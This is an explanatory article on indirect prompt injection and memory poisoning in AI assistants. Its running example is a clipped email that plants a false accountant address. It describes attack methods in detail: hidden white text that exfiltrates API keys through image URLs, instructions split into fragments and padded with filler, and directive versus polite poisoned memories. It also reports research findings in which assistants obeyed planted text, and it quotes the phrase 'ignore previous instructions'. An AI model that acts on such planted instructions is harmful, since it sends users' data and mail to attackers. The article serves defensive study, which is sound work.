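# Detecting Malicious Instructions Disguised as Trusted Content in AI Assistants and Personal Knowledge Stores

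## How an AI assistant comes to read and act on stored text

An AI assistant is a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) connected to tools such as mail, search and files, so that it can act for a user. The user's request rarely contains everything the task needs, so the assistant looks things up in notes, emails, documents, web pages and records it wrote earlier. The saved text it can search is its knowledge store. Because the assistant acts with the user's permissions, anyone who can get a few sentences into the store may be able to influence what happens to the user's mail and files without a password.

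Suppose a self-employed person keeps 5,000 notes. The owner wrote some of them and clipped others from email and the web. An AI assistant can search all the notes and send email. One of the clipped messages says, politely, that the accountant's email address has changed, and gives the new one. A stranger wrote the message and owns the new address. Some weeks later, the owner types, "Send the March invoices to my accountant."

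### One request, step by step

A language model on its own cannot open a mailbox. An ordinary program, the application, sits around it and does the opening and sending. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the exchange between the two: the application sends the model a request together with a list of tools, the model returns a proposed tool call, the application's code runs that call, and the result goes back to the model in a second request. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool*, a training page for developers, has the same sequence. For the invoices it goes roughly like this:

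1. The application assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. At this point the context holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool, and the owner's sentence.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here the call is a search of the notes for the accountant's email address.
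3. The application runs the search and adds the results to the context. The clipped message is among them. An older note with the real address may be there too, but the clipped message explains why that address no longer applies.
4. From this longer context the model outputs a second tool call: an email with the invoices attached, to the new address.
5. The application sends the email from the owner's account.
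6. The model outputs a closing message, which tells the owner that the invoices have gone to the accountant.

No component malfunctioned.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the loop as *c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ *τ*ₖ, so the context after round *k* is the earlier context with the new turn appended and nothing removed. A sentence that arrives with the first search result is still in the context at the fourth tool call, and the model processes it again each time. They sorted attacks on an undefended assistant by the round in which the hostile text first arrived, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office-style tasks for testing such attacks. In four-round tasks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted) was 60.5% for text that arrived in the first round, 15.4% for the second, 5.9% for the third and zero for the fourth. Part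 of that decline is almost automatic, since text that arrives with the last tool result has hardly any later calls to influence. Still, lookups tend to come early in a task, and the accountant note enters the context through a lookup.

The joining in step 3 also means that the model receives the system prompt, the owner's request and the clipped message as one flat sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sequence has no structural distinction between instructions and data. Applications put markers around the different parts, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has learned to treat the parts differently only to some degree.

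### How the search picks its notes

Putting 5,000 notes into the context for every request would be slow and expensive, where it is possible at all. So the application retrieves a few, and the usual way to choose them is by similarity of meaning. A separate, smaller model turns each text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. The application then compares the list for the query with the list for each note, most often by the cosine of the angle between them:

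similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. In an example on Sentence Transformers' *Usage* page, the software turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers. "The weather is lovely today" scores 0.67 against "It's so sunny outside!" and 0.10 against "He drove to the stadium."

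Those two weather sentences share no content words. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide makes the same point by setting similarity of meaning beside plain word overlap, for the query "When did we go to the moon?":

| Stored text | Similarity of meaning | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious." | 28% | 40% |
| "The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong." | 43% | 27% |
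| "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969." | 65% | 0% |

Word overlap puts the moon cake first. Similarity of meaning puts it last, and puts the sentence with the answer at the top.

OpenAI's system cuts each file into pieces of at most 800 tokens, each overlapping the next by 400, and returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more. With OpenAI's *File search* tool, which searches by both meaning and keywords, the model can start a search itself, so the owner doesn't have to request one and may not know that it took place.

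The score depends only on the query and the stored text, not on who wrote the text or how it got into the store. A stranger's message can therefore rank as high as the owner's own note. A message entirely about the accountant's address, for example, will score very high for a query about that address. A developer can narrow the search with extra fields, and OpenAI allows each file up to 16 attributes that a search can filter on. One of these could record where the file came from, but that helps only if someone filled it in when the file was saved.

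### Memory that the assistant writes itself

Many assistants also keep a memory, which is a part of the knowledge store that the assistant itself writes to and then reads in later sessions. It might hold the owner's preferred invoice format or the accountant's name.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of writing to an assistant's memory. In one, the model calls a memory tool to save something, just as it would call a tool to send mail. In the other, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to keep, sometimes only after it ends. Systems also differ in how they read memories back. Some fetch the memories most similar to the new request, some have another model select the relevant ones, and some place every stored memory in the context.

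The trigger for a write matters for security. The user may explicitly ask the assistant to save something ("remember that I invoice in euros"), but Dash and colleagues identify three other triggers that need not involve such a request. The system prompt may contain a standing policy to save whatever seems important, which leaves the choice to the model. The application may summarize a long conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Some assistants also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

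*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that work through memory, represents retrieval as *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). Before session *t* begins, the retrieval step ρ takes the user's new request *x*ₜ and the memory *M*ₜ₋₁ left by the previous session, and returns the memories *c*ₜ that the model will read. Anything stored in an earlier session can therefore reach the model before it takes any action in the new one, even if the page or email it came from is not present.

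### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, in its first form, was something a user did. A person typed text into a chatbot to make it drop its restrictions or reveal its hidden instructions, and the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what happens when they are different people. They introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions placed in content that the assistant reads while working for someone else, and gave the first systematic account of it, with a taxonomy of the harms it could cause. (The software developer Simon Willison was already crediting the term to Greshake's team in April 2023.)

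In a direct attack the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect attack the user is the victim. The victim asks for something innocent, such as a summary of a web page, and sees only the assistant's reply. The attacker has no connection to the assistant and may have written the text the assistant reads months earlier.

Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on an assistant they built around GPT-4, with tools for web search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one demonstration, the assistant read an incoming email containing instructions, looked up the owner's contacts and forwarded the message to them, so that it could infect their assistants too. The researchers also hid instructions in a web page where a human visitor would not see them, and Bing Chat followed them. Bing Chat's filter was aimed at user input. They noticed that it ended the session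 when a user typed a known trick for getting around its restrictions, but that the model followed the same sort of prompt when it came from a web page.

These were demonstrations in which the home-made assistant's tools returned prepared content. They showed that such attacks can work but did not measure how often. Later measurements show that the success rate depends on the model and on the attacker's effort.

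### Memory poisoning

One of the 2023 demonstrations looked ahead. The home-made assistant read a hostile text and saved part of it to its memory. The researchers then reset it, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation back from memory, at which point the instructions took hold again. (The payload was harmless: it made the assistant talk like a pirate.)

This persistent form is now known as memory poisoning, which means getting false or malicious text saved so that it affects later sessions. An ordinary injection has to be in the context each time the attacker wants an effect, whereas according to Dash and colleagues, memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

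After a poisoned entry is saved, the attack still needs a later search to retrieve it and the model to act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the same three conditions (writing, retrieval and use). It also notes, importantly for defence, that the program that writes the memory may summarise or reword the text, so the saved entry can keep the attacker's meaning without containing any of the original words.

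Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models current in spring 2026. They planted text in otherwise ordinary documents, such as news articles, contracts and code, to make the assistant save an invented fact about its user. In the condition where the model had its own memory tool and the invented fact was meant to change later actions, the share of attempts that produced a saved memory ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. Success depended a lot on the wording of the planted text. Pulipaka and colleagues found their wording through an automated search over many drafts, while an older, simpler attack, a fake user review, succeeded in 3% of attempts on GPT-5.4.

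Once the planted memory was saved, the models behaved much more alike. When the owner's next request was related to the memory, it was retrieved in 94 to 98% of cases, and the model then acted on it in 60 to 89% of those cases. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13 and 18%. With a separate program managing the memory and a related request, the attack succeeded at all three stages (saving, retrieval and action) in 3% to 66% of cases. The 3% was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got nearly all of its protection at the saving stage, where it let through 5.5% of the writes (5.5% × 94% × 60% ≈ 3%).

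That is a problem for the owner of the 5,000 notes, because the owner clipped the accountant message and it never had to get past the model at that moment. The first condition held from the start, and a request to send something to the accountant is very closely related to the note.

### Who is trusted, and what the attacker can do

The sources of text in an assistant's context differ in authority, meaning their standing to direct the assistant. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the typical order, from highest to lowest, as the developer, the operator who runs the service, the user, and the environment, which covers web pages, incoming mail and everything else that tools return. The clipped message belongs to the environment, even though it is now stored among the owner's notes. Chu argues that most assistants get this order backwards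 in practice and treat text from the environment as highly trusted.

The attacker in the accountant case is weak by the standards of computer security. Dash and colleagues specify that this kind of attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the model's internal reasoning. The attacker also does not know which model the assistant runs on or what else is in the store. They can place text where the assistant or its owner is likely to pick it up, by sending an email, putting up a web page or sharing a document, and then wait. Attackers who have stolen the owner's password or altered the software pose a different and older problem.

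The stranger doesn't need to know much about the recipients. Most self-employed people have an accountant, and most will eventually send that accountant something confidential, so the stranger can send the same courteous message to a thousand self-employed people.

The attack is also hard to notice while it happens. Chu observes that when an attack crosses from one session to another, the planting looks like a normal write to memory, the exploitation looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Here, the owner saved a note about an address on the day of the clipping, and the assistant sent mail, which it had permission to do, on the day of the invoices. A program led in this way to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them is called a "confused deputy".

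Would a program that looks for malicious text have flagged the note? Would a security tool have noticed that the email went to the wrong person? What could the owner, who has no security department, have done beforehand?

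## Why the same sentence can be a proper request or an attack

A content detector is a program that classifies text as malicious or harmless from the text alone. Suppose the owner of the 5,000 notes had run one on the clipped message about the accountant's new email address. A real accountant announcing a real change could have written the same message, word for word. The detector would give the same result in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

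Making that thought precise requires keeping apart an instruction, data and authority, which discussions of prompt injection often merge.

### Instruction, data and authority

A sentence's wording makes it an instruction, so "Send the report" and "add two eggs" are instructions wherever they appear. A program can recognise most instructions by their grammar.

Data is a role that text plays in a task. Text is data when the assistant is supposed to work on it, for example by summarising it, and not to carry it out. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into a definition. They treat a language model as a function with two inputs, one for the task and one for the material. They then take a short probe, such as "Tell me what a group of crows is called", and try the same words in each input. In the task input, the model should answer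 the question (the word is "murder"). In the material input, when the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, the probe is just one more sentence to judge. The separation score is the average difference between the two behaviours:

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *s* is the task, *d* is the material, *x* is the probe, *g* gives the model's distribution of outputs, and *D* measures how far apart two distributions are. A model that joined its two inputs together would score zero. None of the models tested scored high. Those models are now old, but it remains true that the probe is the same string in both positions, so inspecting the string cannot show whether it is data.

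Permission to publish text doesn't include authority to direct the assistant that reads it, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*. They studied a seller who controls only the text attached to their own product. The planted text directed the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. It changed no facts about the product and contained nothing private about the user. With GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models playing the users, the share of users who chose the product rose by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. Simulated users may be easier to persuade than real ones. Still, the resulting advice could be accurate and relevant while serving a seller who had no authority to direct the assistant.

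Suppose the owner once wrote in a note, "Always copy my accountant." This is an instruction from someone with authority over the assistant. The assistant should probably follow it when sending an invoice but not when writing to the owner's doctor, because the instruction has the owner's authority only where the owner meant it to apply, and the owner was presumably thinking of business mail.

If the same four words appear in a supplier's email, "my accountant" means the supplier's accountant. The request may be reasonable, but it is up to the owner whether to agree to it. The assistant would be wrong to adopt it as a rule, even if the supplier meant no harm. Zverev and colleagues give a small example of this with no attacker involved. They asked a model to summarise some emails, including a friendly message about a team-building event that asked the recipient to send back a confirmation. The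 model sent the confirmation.

A recipe is almost all imperatives, so a detector that flagged imperatives would flag every recipe in the knowledge store. If the owner asks for a summary, the recipe is only data. If the owner says, "Order what I need for this," the assistant should buy what the recipe lists, because the owner has given the recipe some authority. That authority wouldn't cover a last step that asked for the owner's contact list. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Send the completed report to the address below," which is content to report when the user wants the document summarised, but a legitimate command when the user wants the document's instructions carried out.

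### The quiz with a hidden sixth problem

It can be quite unclear how far such a loan extends, as Howard (2026) found with an algebra quiz in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. The printed page had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. Howard made two PDF files that looked the same on the page, but one had extra material in its text layer, which software extracts and a human reader doesn't see. The additions included an instruction for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, a line from *The Shining*, and a sixth problem: solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0, showing all steps.

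Howard gave each file to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. With the ordinary file, both solved what was on the page. With the altered file, neither produced the borrowed line or the signature, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity. Both solved the sixth problem correctly (*t* is 3 or 8). Claude added that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it was included for completeness. Codex acknowledged in its answer sheet that the sixth problem was missing from the visible quiz, then immediately wrote that it treated notes directed at AI as document content and not as instructions.

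Each assistant was run only once on each file, so the results don't give a failure rate. Claude's behaviour is easy to defend, since a problem can drop off a printed page by accident and Claude disclosed what it had done. The case is useful because the sixth problem has the same form as the other five. The user had asked for answers to "the attached Algebra II quiz", which authorized the assistant to work on the quiz's problems. Unlike the strange requests, the hidden problem didn't look out of place, and its wording couldn't show whether it belonged to the quiz. That depended on what the user meant by the quiz.

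### The argument against exact detection

The argument has three premises:

1. A content detector receives the text and nothing else. It therefore gives identical texts the same verdict or, if it uses chance, the same probability of being flagged.
2. Whether a request is malicious depends partly on who is making it and what the owner has authorised.
3. Some texts could come either from a person entitled to make the request or from a person who isn't.

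It follows that no content detector is right about every text in every situation.

In the accountant message, the new address might belong to the accountant or to a stranger. The text, including the address, is the same in both situations.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) proves a version of this for the assistant itself, taking into account everything it can observe, including the conversation, its memory and the results of any checks. Suppose an action is proper in one situation and an attack in another, and the assistant's observations are identical in both. If it takes the action with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the proper action with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, however capable the assistant is.

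The proof is two lines long, but the theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't prove that every deployment has one. They argue that such pairs will become more common as assistants do more on their own, which is plausible but still a forecast.

The result also doesn't determine how often a detector is wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 messages announcing an accountant's new address is fraudulent, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the fraudulent ones from the rest. A detector that passes every message is right 99% of the time but misses every attack.

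### Objections

Many real attacks have typical wording, and a detector that catches those is worth having. But attackers choose their words. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. An attack can even use harmless wording. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the larger version of Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 gave genuine injections worded this way an attack probability of at most 0.005. The fact that many attacks have typical wording is therefore a reason to expect good results against careless attackers, but it does not refute the third premise.

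Another objection is that the detector can also receive the user's request, which would settle many doubtful cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built pairs of emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, the first email claims that company rules have "pre-authorized" the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, and the second says that an automated reply would be fine. If the user has asked only for a summary, the assistant shouldn't reply to either. If the user has asked it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts, a reply is proper. The proper action here depends mostly on the user's request, so a detector that has the request can do much better than one that doesn't.

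This objection means abandoning detection from content alone, though, and it helps least when the user's request requires information that the attacker supplies. To send the invoices, the assistant needs the accountant's address, and the clipped message contains one. The older note with a different address is a reason for suspicion, but a real change of address would also contradict it.

Chang and colleagues give the example of an email reading "Please get back to me with the IPO details", which may be legitimate from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. A detector could separate the two if it were told the source. This is the strongest objection to the argument that the text alone is not enough, but accepting it means accepting the argument's conclusion, because the deciding information comes from outside the text. It also leaves open how the detector would learn the source.

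If a model is told the source of a message only through text, an attacker can forge that source. According to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), researchers forged the author line of a comment on the code-sharing site GitHub to make it appear to come from the project's maintainer. Coding assistants asked to apply the maintainer's fix would run the attacker's command if the developer approved the step. The forged punctuation around the name didn't have to be correct, because a language model guesses where one field ends and the next begins instead of following strict rules as an ordinary program does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar weakness with email. Their most common successful trick was a fake earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as the user's permission.

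A better method is a provenance label, which records the channel text arrived by when it is saved. Ordinary software can write and check the label without using a model to interpret the text. Even a correct label doesn't fully settle whether to follow an instruction. Chang and colleagues note that a trusted source doesn't authorise every instruction it carries, since a colleague can be dishonest and an attacker can tamper with a trusted document. An untrusted source may also hold information the task needs. The accountant's real announcement would also come from an unfamiliar address, so a rule that ignored such mail would miss the real change as well as the fake one. A phone call to the accountant's old number would tell them apart. The call makes the observations differ, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem no longer applies to that pair.

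### The SMSR theorem

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), named after the defence it proposes, "Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval", gives a theorem specifically about knowledge stores. The theorem concerns a filter *f* that takes a stored note *m* and a query *q* and returns 1 to let the note into the context or 0 to keep it out. The filter uses only content and is deterministic, so the same note and query always give the same result.

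The theorem assumes that for any query and any chosen level of similarity, some natural-sounding text has an embedding at least that similar to the query's. Under this assumption, no such filter can guarantee any limit below 100% on the chance of a successful attack by someone with unlimited resources who adapts to the filter. There is always some hostile note *m*\* with *f*(*m*\*, *q*) = 1.

In the proof, the attacker writes that note by working out the embedding of the query they expect, writing a fluent passage on the same topic, and adding a false claim. If the passage is long enough, the false claim hardly changes its embedding. The note is then fluent and relevant, so the filter lets it through and the model repeats the claim.

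As worded, the theorem is too broad, because a filter that blocks every note is deterministic and uses only content, yet admits no hostile notes. The proof covers only filters that admit any fluent text close enough to the query. To extend it to other filters, we must also assume that the filter has to admit every legitimate note and that some hostile note could have been legitimate in other circumstances. With those assumptions, the result is the same as the accountant argument. The assumption about fluent text still matters because it means the attacker can get the hostile note retrieved as well as admitted.

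The guarantee is also about the worst case, and a defence without one can still do well on average. Sharma tested 15 questions about the policies of an invented company. A filter that combined a keyword list with two statistical checks lowered the success rate of the simplest attack from 93.3% to 86.7%, a difference of one question, and stopped none of the attacks written to evade it. This mainly shows that the filter was weak, though Sharma takes it as empirical confirmation of the theorem. A different defence, with no record of sources and no guarantee, held the success rate of a similar attack to 3.8% over 450 trials. It compares the model's answer using the stored notes with its answer without them, and uses the second if they disagree. The 3.8% probably makes this defence look better than it is. A model can't know an invented company's rules, so the check would presumably reject true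 notes about them too.

Sharma concludes that guaranteed protection has to start when a note is saved, and has the application cryptographically sign each note it writes. The signatures stopped every attack by someone who could write directly to the database but didn't have the signing key. But a false note that came in through the application's normal route received a valid signature, and with signatures as the only defense, the attack still succeeded 93 to 100% of the time. The accountant message took this route, and the owner's software would have signed it because a signature proves which program saved a note, not who wrote it.

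### Why SQL injection had a fix

Computer security has dealt before with data that gets treated as instructions. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a piece of SQL into a field on a web form, such as the one for a name. If the website pastes the name into the middle of a command, the database may run the attacker's SQL as part of it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as a value, whatever characters it contains.

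David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure. A database can enforce a boundary between commands and data because it has separate operations for running a command and storing a value. A language model has no such boundary, even with special training or markers around the data, because its only operation is predicting the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting what it can do rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from it.

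Some researchers are trying to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the usual embedding of each token marked as data, which signals to the model, from its first layer onward, which tokens it may act on. Models built this way scored better on Zverev and colleagues' separation measure, even without special safety training. This weakens the claim that language models can't represent the difference at all. But the separation is still a learned tendency, without the guarantee that a parameterised query provides, and the application has to know which tokens to mark.

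Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not solve the accountant's problem, because the clipped message needs no instruction to succeed. An assistant that treated it purely as data could still look up the accountant's address and find the stranger's. David C's argument, which concerns how a model processes text, is therefore independent of the argument against exact detection, which concerns what information the text contains. Parameterised queries have the same limit. If a customer types a false address into a web form, the database will store it safely as an address.

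## How a malicious note is made to look ordinary

Before the assistant acts on a clipped message, the owner has probably glanced at it, and a content detector may have scanned it. The owner sees a page, the detector receives a string of characters, and the assistant's model receives that string along with everything else in its context. A disguise that works on one of them can therefore fail on another.

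In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) distinguishes two kinds of camouflage. An attacker can hide or transform the text itself (perceptual camouflage) or make it part of something that looks legitimate, such as a bug report or a calendar invitation (semantic camouflage). A CV with white text on a white background uses both, since the CV looks legitimate and the white text is invisible. The message about the accountant's new address uses only semantic camouflage, so the owner could read every word and still save it.

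### Text that people cannot see

*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity demonstrated in August 2025. He used a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings, but he had hidden about 300 words in it, in white text at font size one. Either someone shared the document to the victim's Google Drive or the victim uploaded it. The victim had connected the Drive to ChatGPT and asked for a summary of a recent meeting.

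In the hidden text, Bargury told ChatGPT that the request for a summary was a mistake. He asked it to search the Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use to get into online services) and to put them into the web address of an image. ChatGPT loaded the image as soon as it displayed its reply, and loading it sent the keys to the attacker without the victim having to click on anything.

Zenity Labs' own account, *AgentFlayer*, reports that the first attempt failed because OpenAI checked image addresses before loading them, and the attacker's address didn't pass. The researchers then moved the image to a Microsoft hosting service, which passed the check and let them log every request. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that OpenAI quickly patched this vulnerability, but that the underlying method remained possible. It adds that the attack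 could leak only small amounts of data, not whole documents.

The hidden text had a heading that labelled it as instructions for ChatGPT, and a list of prohibitions in capital letters. Anyone who saw it would have been suspicious, so only the colour and size of the letters disguised it.

Instructions can be hidden in an ordinary-looking file because software that extracts text usually collects the characters and ignores how they look. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI assistants that help investigators examine seized files, compares what the human examiner can see with what reaches the model. White text on a white page in a PDF is invisible to the examiner, but extraction tools and the model can read it. An examiner who looks only at the picture will also miss text in a photograph's metadata, but that text reaches the model only if the software extracts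 the metadata as text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes other tricks, including comments in a web page's code, which browsers don't display, and altered fonts that show one letter on the screen while the file contains another.

Some web pages already contain hidden instructions for AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive, along with results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 instances. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Many had nothing to do with attacking a user, including around 4,100 instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material.

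In 99% of instances, the text instructed the model to abandon its task and do something else. But Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so the figure doesn't show that nearly all attackers are this blunt. Their search would have missed a polite note about an accountant, which contains no such phrase.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how 13 models responded to such pages. The models complied in up to 8% of trials when the page arrived as plain text, and in 0.2 to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Smaller models complied most often with the plain-text pages. A tool that clips web pages as plain text therefore discards clues that would have helped the model resist.

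### What remains after stripping hidden text

Ordinary software can remove much of the hidden text used in attacks, so Schneier was too gloomy about hidden text when he took Bargury's attack as evidence that nobody knows how to defend against such attacks. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web content, includes a cleaning step that removes hidden and off-screen text but preserves visible text. Another step deletes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and handles letters that look alike but have different codes.

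This approach lets software look for text that the model would receive and a person wouldn't see, without having to judge what the words mean. *CrackedPDFs* describes a detector, PhantomLint, that looks for this mismatch in PDFs and web pages. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since newsletters often contain a hidden preview line, but the owner rarely loses much by leaving the hidden text out of a note.

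Stripping doesn't remove visible text, so it would leave the accountant message, all of which is visible, unchanged. An attacker who expects stripping has to write something that a person can read without becoming suspicious, which is easy for a change of address.

A visible, ordinary document can also help the attacker get past a detector. McHugh observes that the document uses up a reviewer's attention and makes the model less likely to expect an instruction. In *Confidently Wrong*, a detector made by ProtectAI gave a harmlessly worded malicious instruction an average attack probability of 0.523 when it appeared alone and 0.070 inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score, so the drop came from the document's ordinary content, not its length.

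### An instruction in pieces

An attacker can also split an instruction across several notes, so that a filter checking one note at a time never receives the whole instruction. In September 2026, Lee, Wei and colleagues tested whether an assistant would put the pieces back together (*Divide and Inject*).

One attack uses two fragments and a cue. Each fragment contains part of what the attacker wants, so one might identify a report and the other a recipient. The cue tells the assistant to combine the fragments and follow the result, but doesn't name an action, a recipient, a tool or any data. The attacker spreads the fragments through thousands of tokens of other text and puts the cue at the end.

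Lee and colleagues then used an automated search to improve the wording. They ran each version on the target assistant. One language model scored how close the attack came to succeeding, and another revised the fragments and the cue. A search could take up to 129 runs. In the paper's example, two halves of a command become two ordinary statements, one about a report and one about a person waiting for it.

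The tests covered seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack accounts, with 81 combinations of user task and attacker's goal for each model. With 8,000 tokens of filler, the average attack success rate was 61.4%. A similar search that kept the instruction in one piece and used no filler reached 32.8%. An existing method that split the instruction without a search reached 5.1%, so splitting alone achieves little.

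They examined the role of the filler on the four models where their method had gained the most:

| Form of the instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

The filler slightly weakened the whole instruction but was essential to the split one. Why it matters so much is unclear.

One fragment was sometimes harmful without the other. When Lee and colleagues removed one fragment from attacks that had succeeded, the remaining fragment and the cue still succeeded in up to 29.3% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of account. The cue alone never succeeded.

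The test most relevant to a store of notes put the fragments in separate tool results, much as if they were in two different notes. The average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. The attack had extra help in this test because each fragment appeared three times and an opening passage encouraged the assistant to retain related information.

These results show that assistants can reassemble a split instruction, but Lee and colleagues left tests against stronger defences to future work. A detector might notice the cue because it is unusual in a note. The attacker also needs a copy of the target assistant to practise on, but the stranger who wrote to the accountant's clients doesn't know which model they use. Success rates also varied widely between models. In the main test, the rate was 91.4% for Gemma-4-31B and 8.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which never followed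 the instruction when the fragments were in separate tool results.

### Commands and polite statements

In the accountant message, the stranger politely mentioned that the address for invoices had changed. This is descriptive wording, which covers false statements of fact and polite requests. Some descriptive messages contain no instruction at all. The stranger could also have used what Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call directive wording, meaning explicit instructions in an authoritative tone. The message would then have said that all invoices must go to the new address from now on and that the assistant must disregard any older one.

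In a few cases from *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of assistants doing simulated office work, it seems to have mattered whether the malicious message gave an order or made a statement. Claude Sonnet received a fake security alert ordering it to update a database. It checked the alert against other sources, found no support for it and left the database alone. It called a second message containing an order a prompt injection, but repeated the attacker's false value in its warning. The attack succeeded with a third message, which only stated that one value did not match another. *ClawSafety* attributes the difference to the assistant's job, which was to report discrepancies during an incident. These are only three cases from different scenarios, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

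Torres and colleagues ran a larger comparison in July 2026 using an attack they named GhostWriter. Their leading example closely resembles the accountant case. In it, an email announces a colleague's new address, the assistant saves it, and the user's later emails to the colleague go to the attacker.

### The GhostWriter study

The victim in the study is an office worker whose assistant processes incoming emails and calendar invitations and writes a memory of each. Torres and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios, some delivered by email and some by invitation, each in a directive and a descriptive version. The attacker had one of four goals: corrupt the assistant's answers or actions, make it disclose private information, make it secretly report on the user's activities, or make it exceed what the user had allowed.

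Before each scenario, the researchers reset the assistant's memory to the state it had reached after a simulated working week of 32 harmless events. They then delivered the hostile message, made an ordinary request related to it, and recorded what the assistant did. They repeated each scenario five times.

The researchers tested five existing memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four models each. Letta saves whole interactions, while some of the others save extracted facts or summaries. ExpeL saves examples of how it completed earlier tasks. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on their own workstation. They used the other three models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, through the providers' online services.

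In the GhostWriter study, about 98% of the payloads (the parts of the messages that served the attacker) ended up in memory. The memory designs explain this rate more than the disguise does, because they saved nearly everything that arrived. Only Mem0 and ExpeL saved fewer than 100% of the payloads, because they rewrite material before saving it and sometimes lost the payload. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, nothing was saved unless the model chose to save it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did.

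With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the later request retrieved the hostile memory about 94% of the time. With Gemini and Llama, the rate was lower, falling to 57% at worst. After retrieval, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in about 60% of cases, averaged over all designs and models.

ExpeL had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this is because ExpeL treats memories as past examples rather than established facts. MemoryOS with Llama also had a low rate, 42%, but mainly because it often failed to carry out the user's request.

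The effect of wording depended on the attacker's goal. Commands worked best for corrupting results and secretly passing on information, with success rates reaching 100% in some combinations, and worst for disclosing private information. Polite messages worked about equally well for all three goals but were much less effective at making the assistant exceed its limits, for example by sending mail that the user had asked to review first. According to the researchers, this is because the assistant can treat a polite suggestion as optional.

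A standard prompt injection from AgentDojo, a blunt command tested for comparison, almost always failed with three of the memory designs. It took effect in 1 to 22% of cases with MemoryOS and in 92% with ExpeL, the design that had best resisted GhostWriter. The comparison somewhat favours GhostWriter, because the AgentDojo text was not written with a later request in mind.

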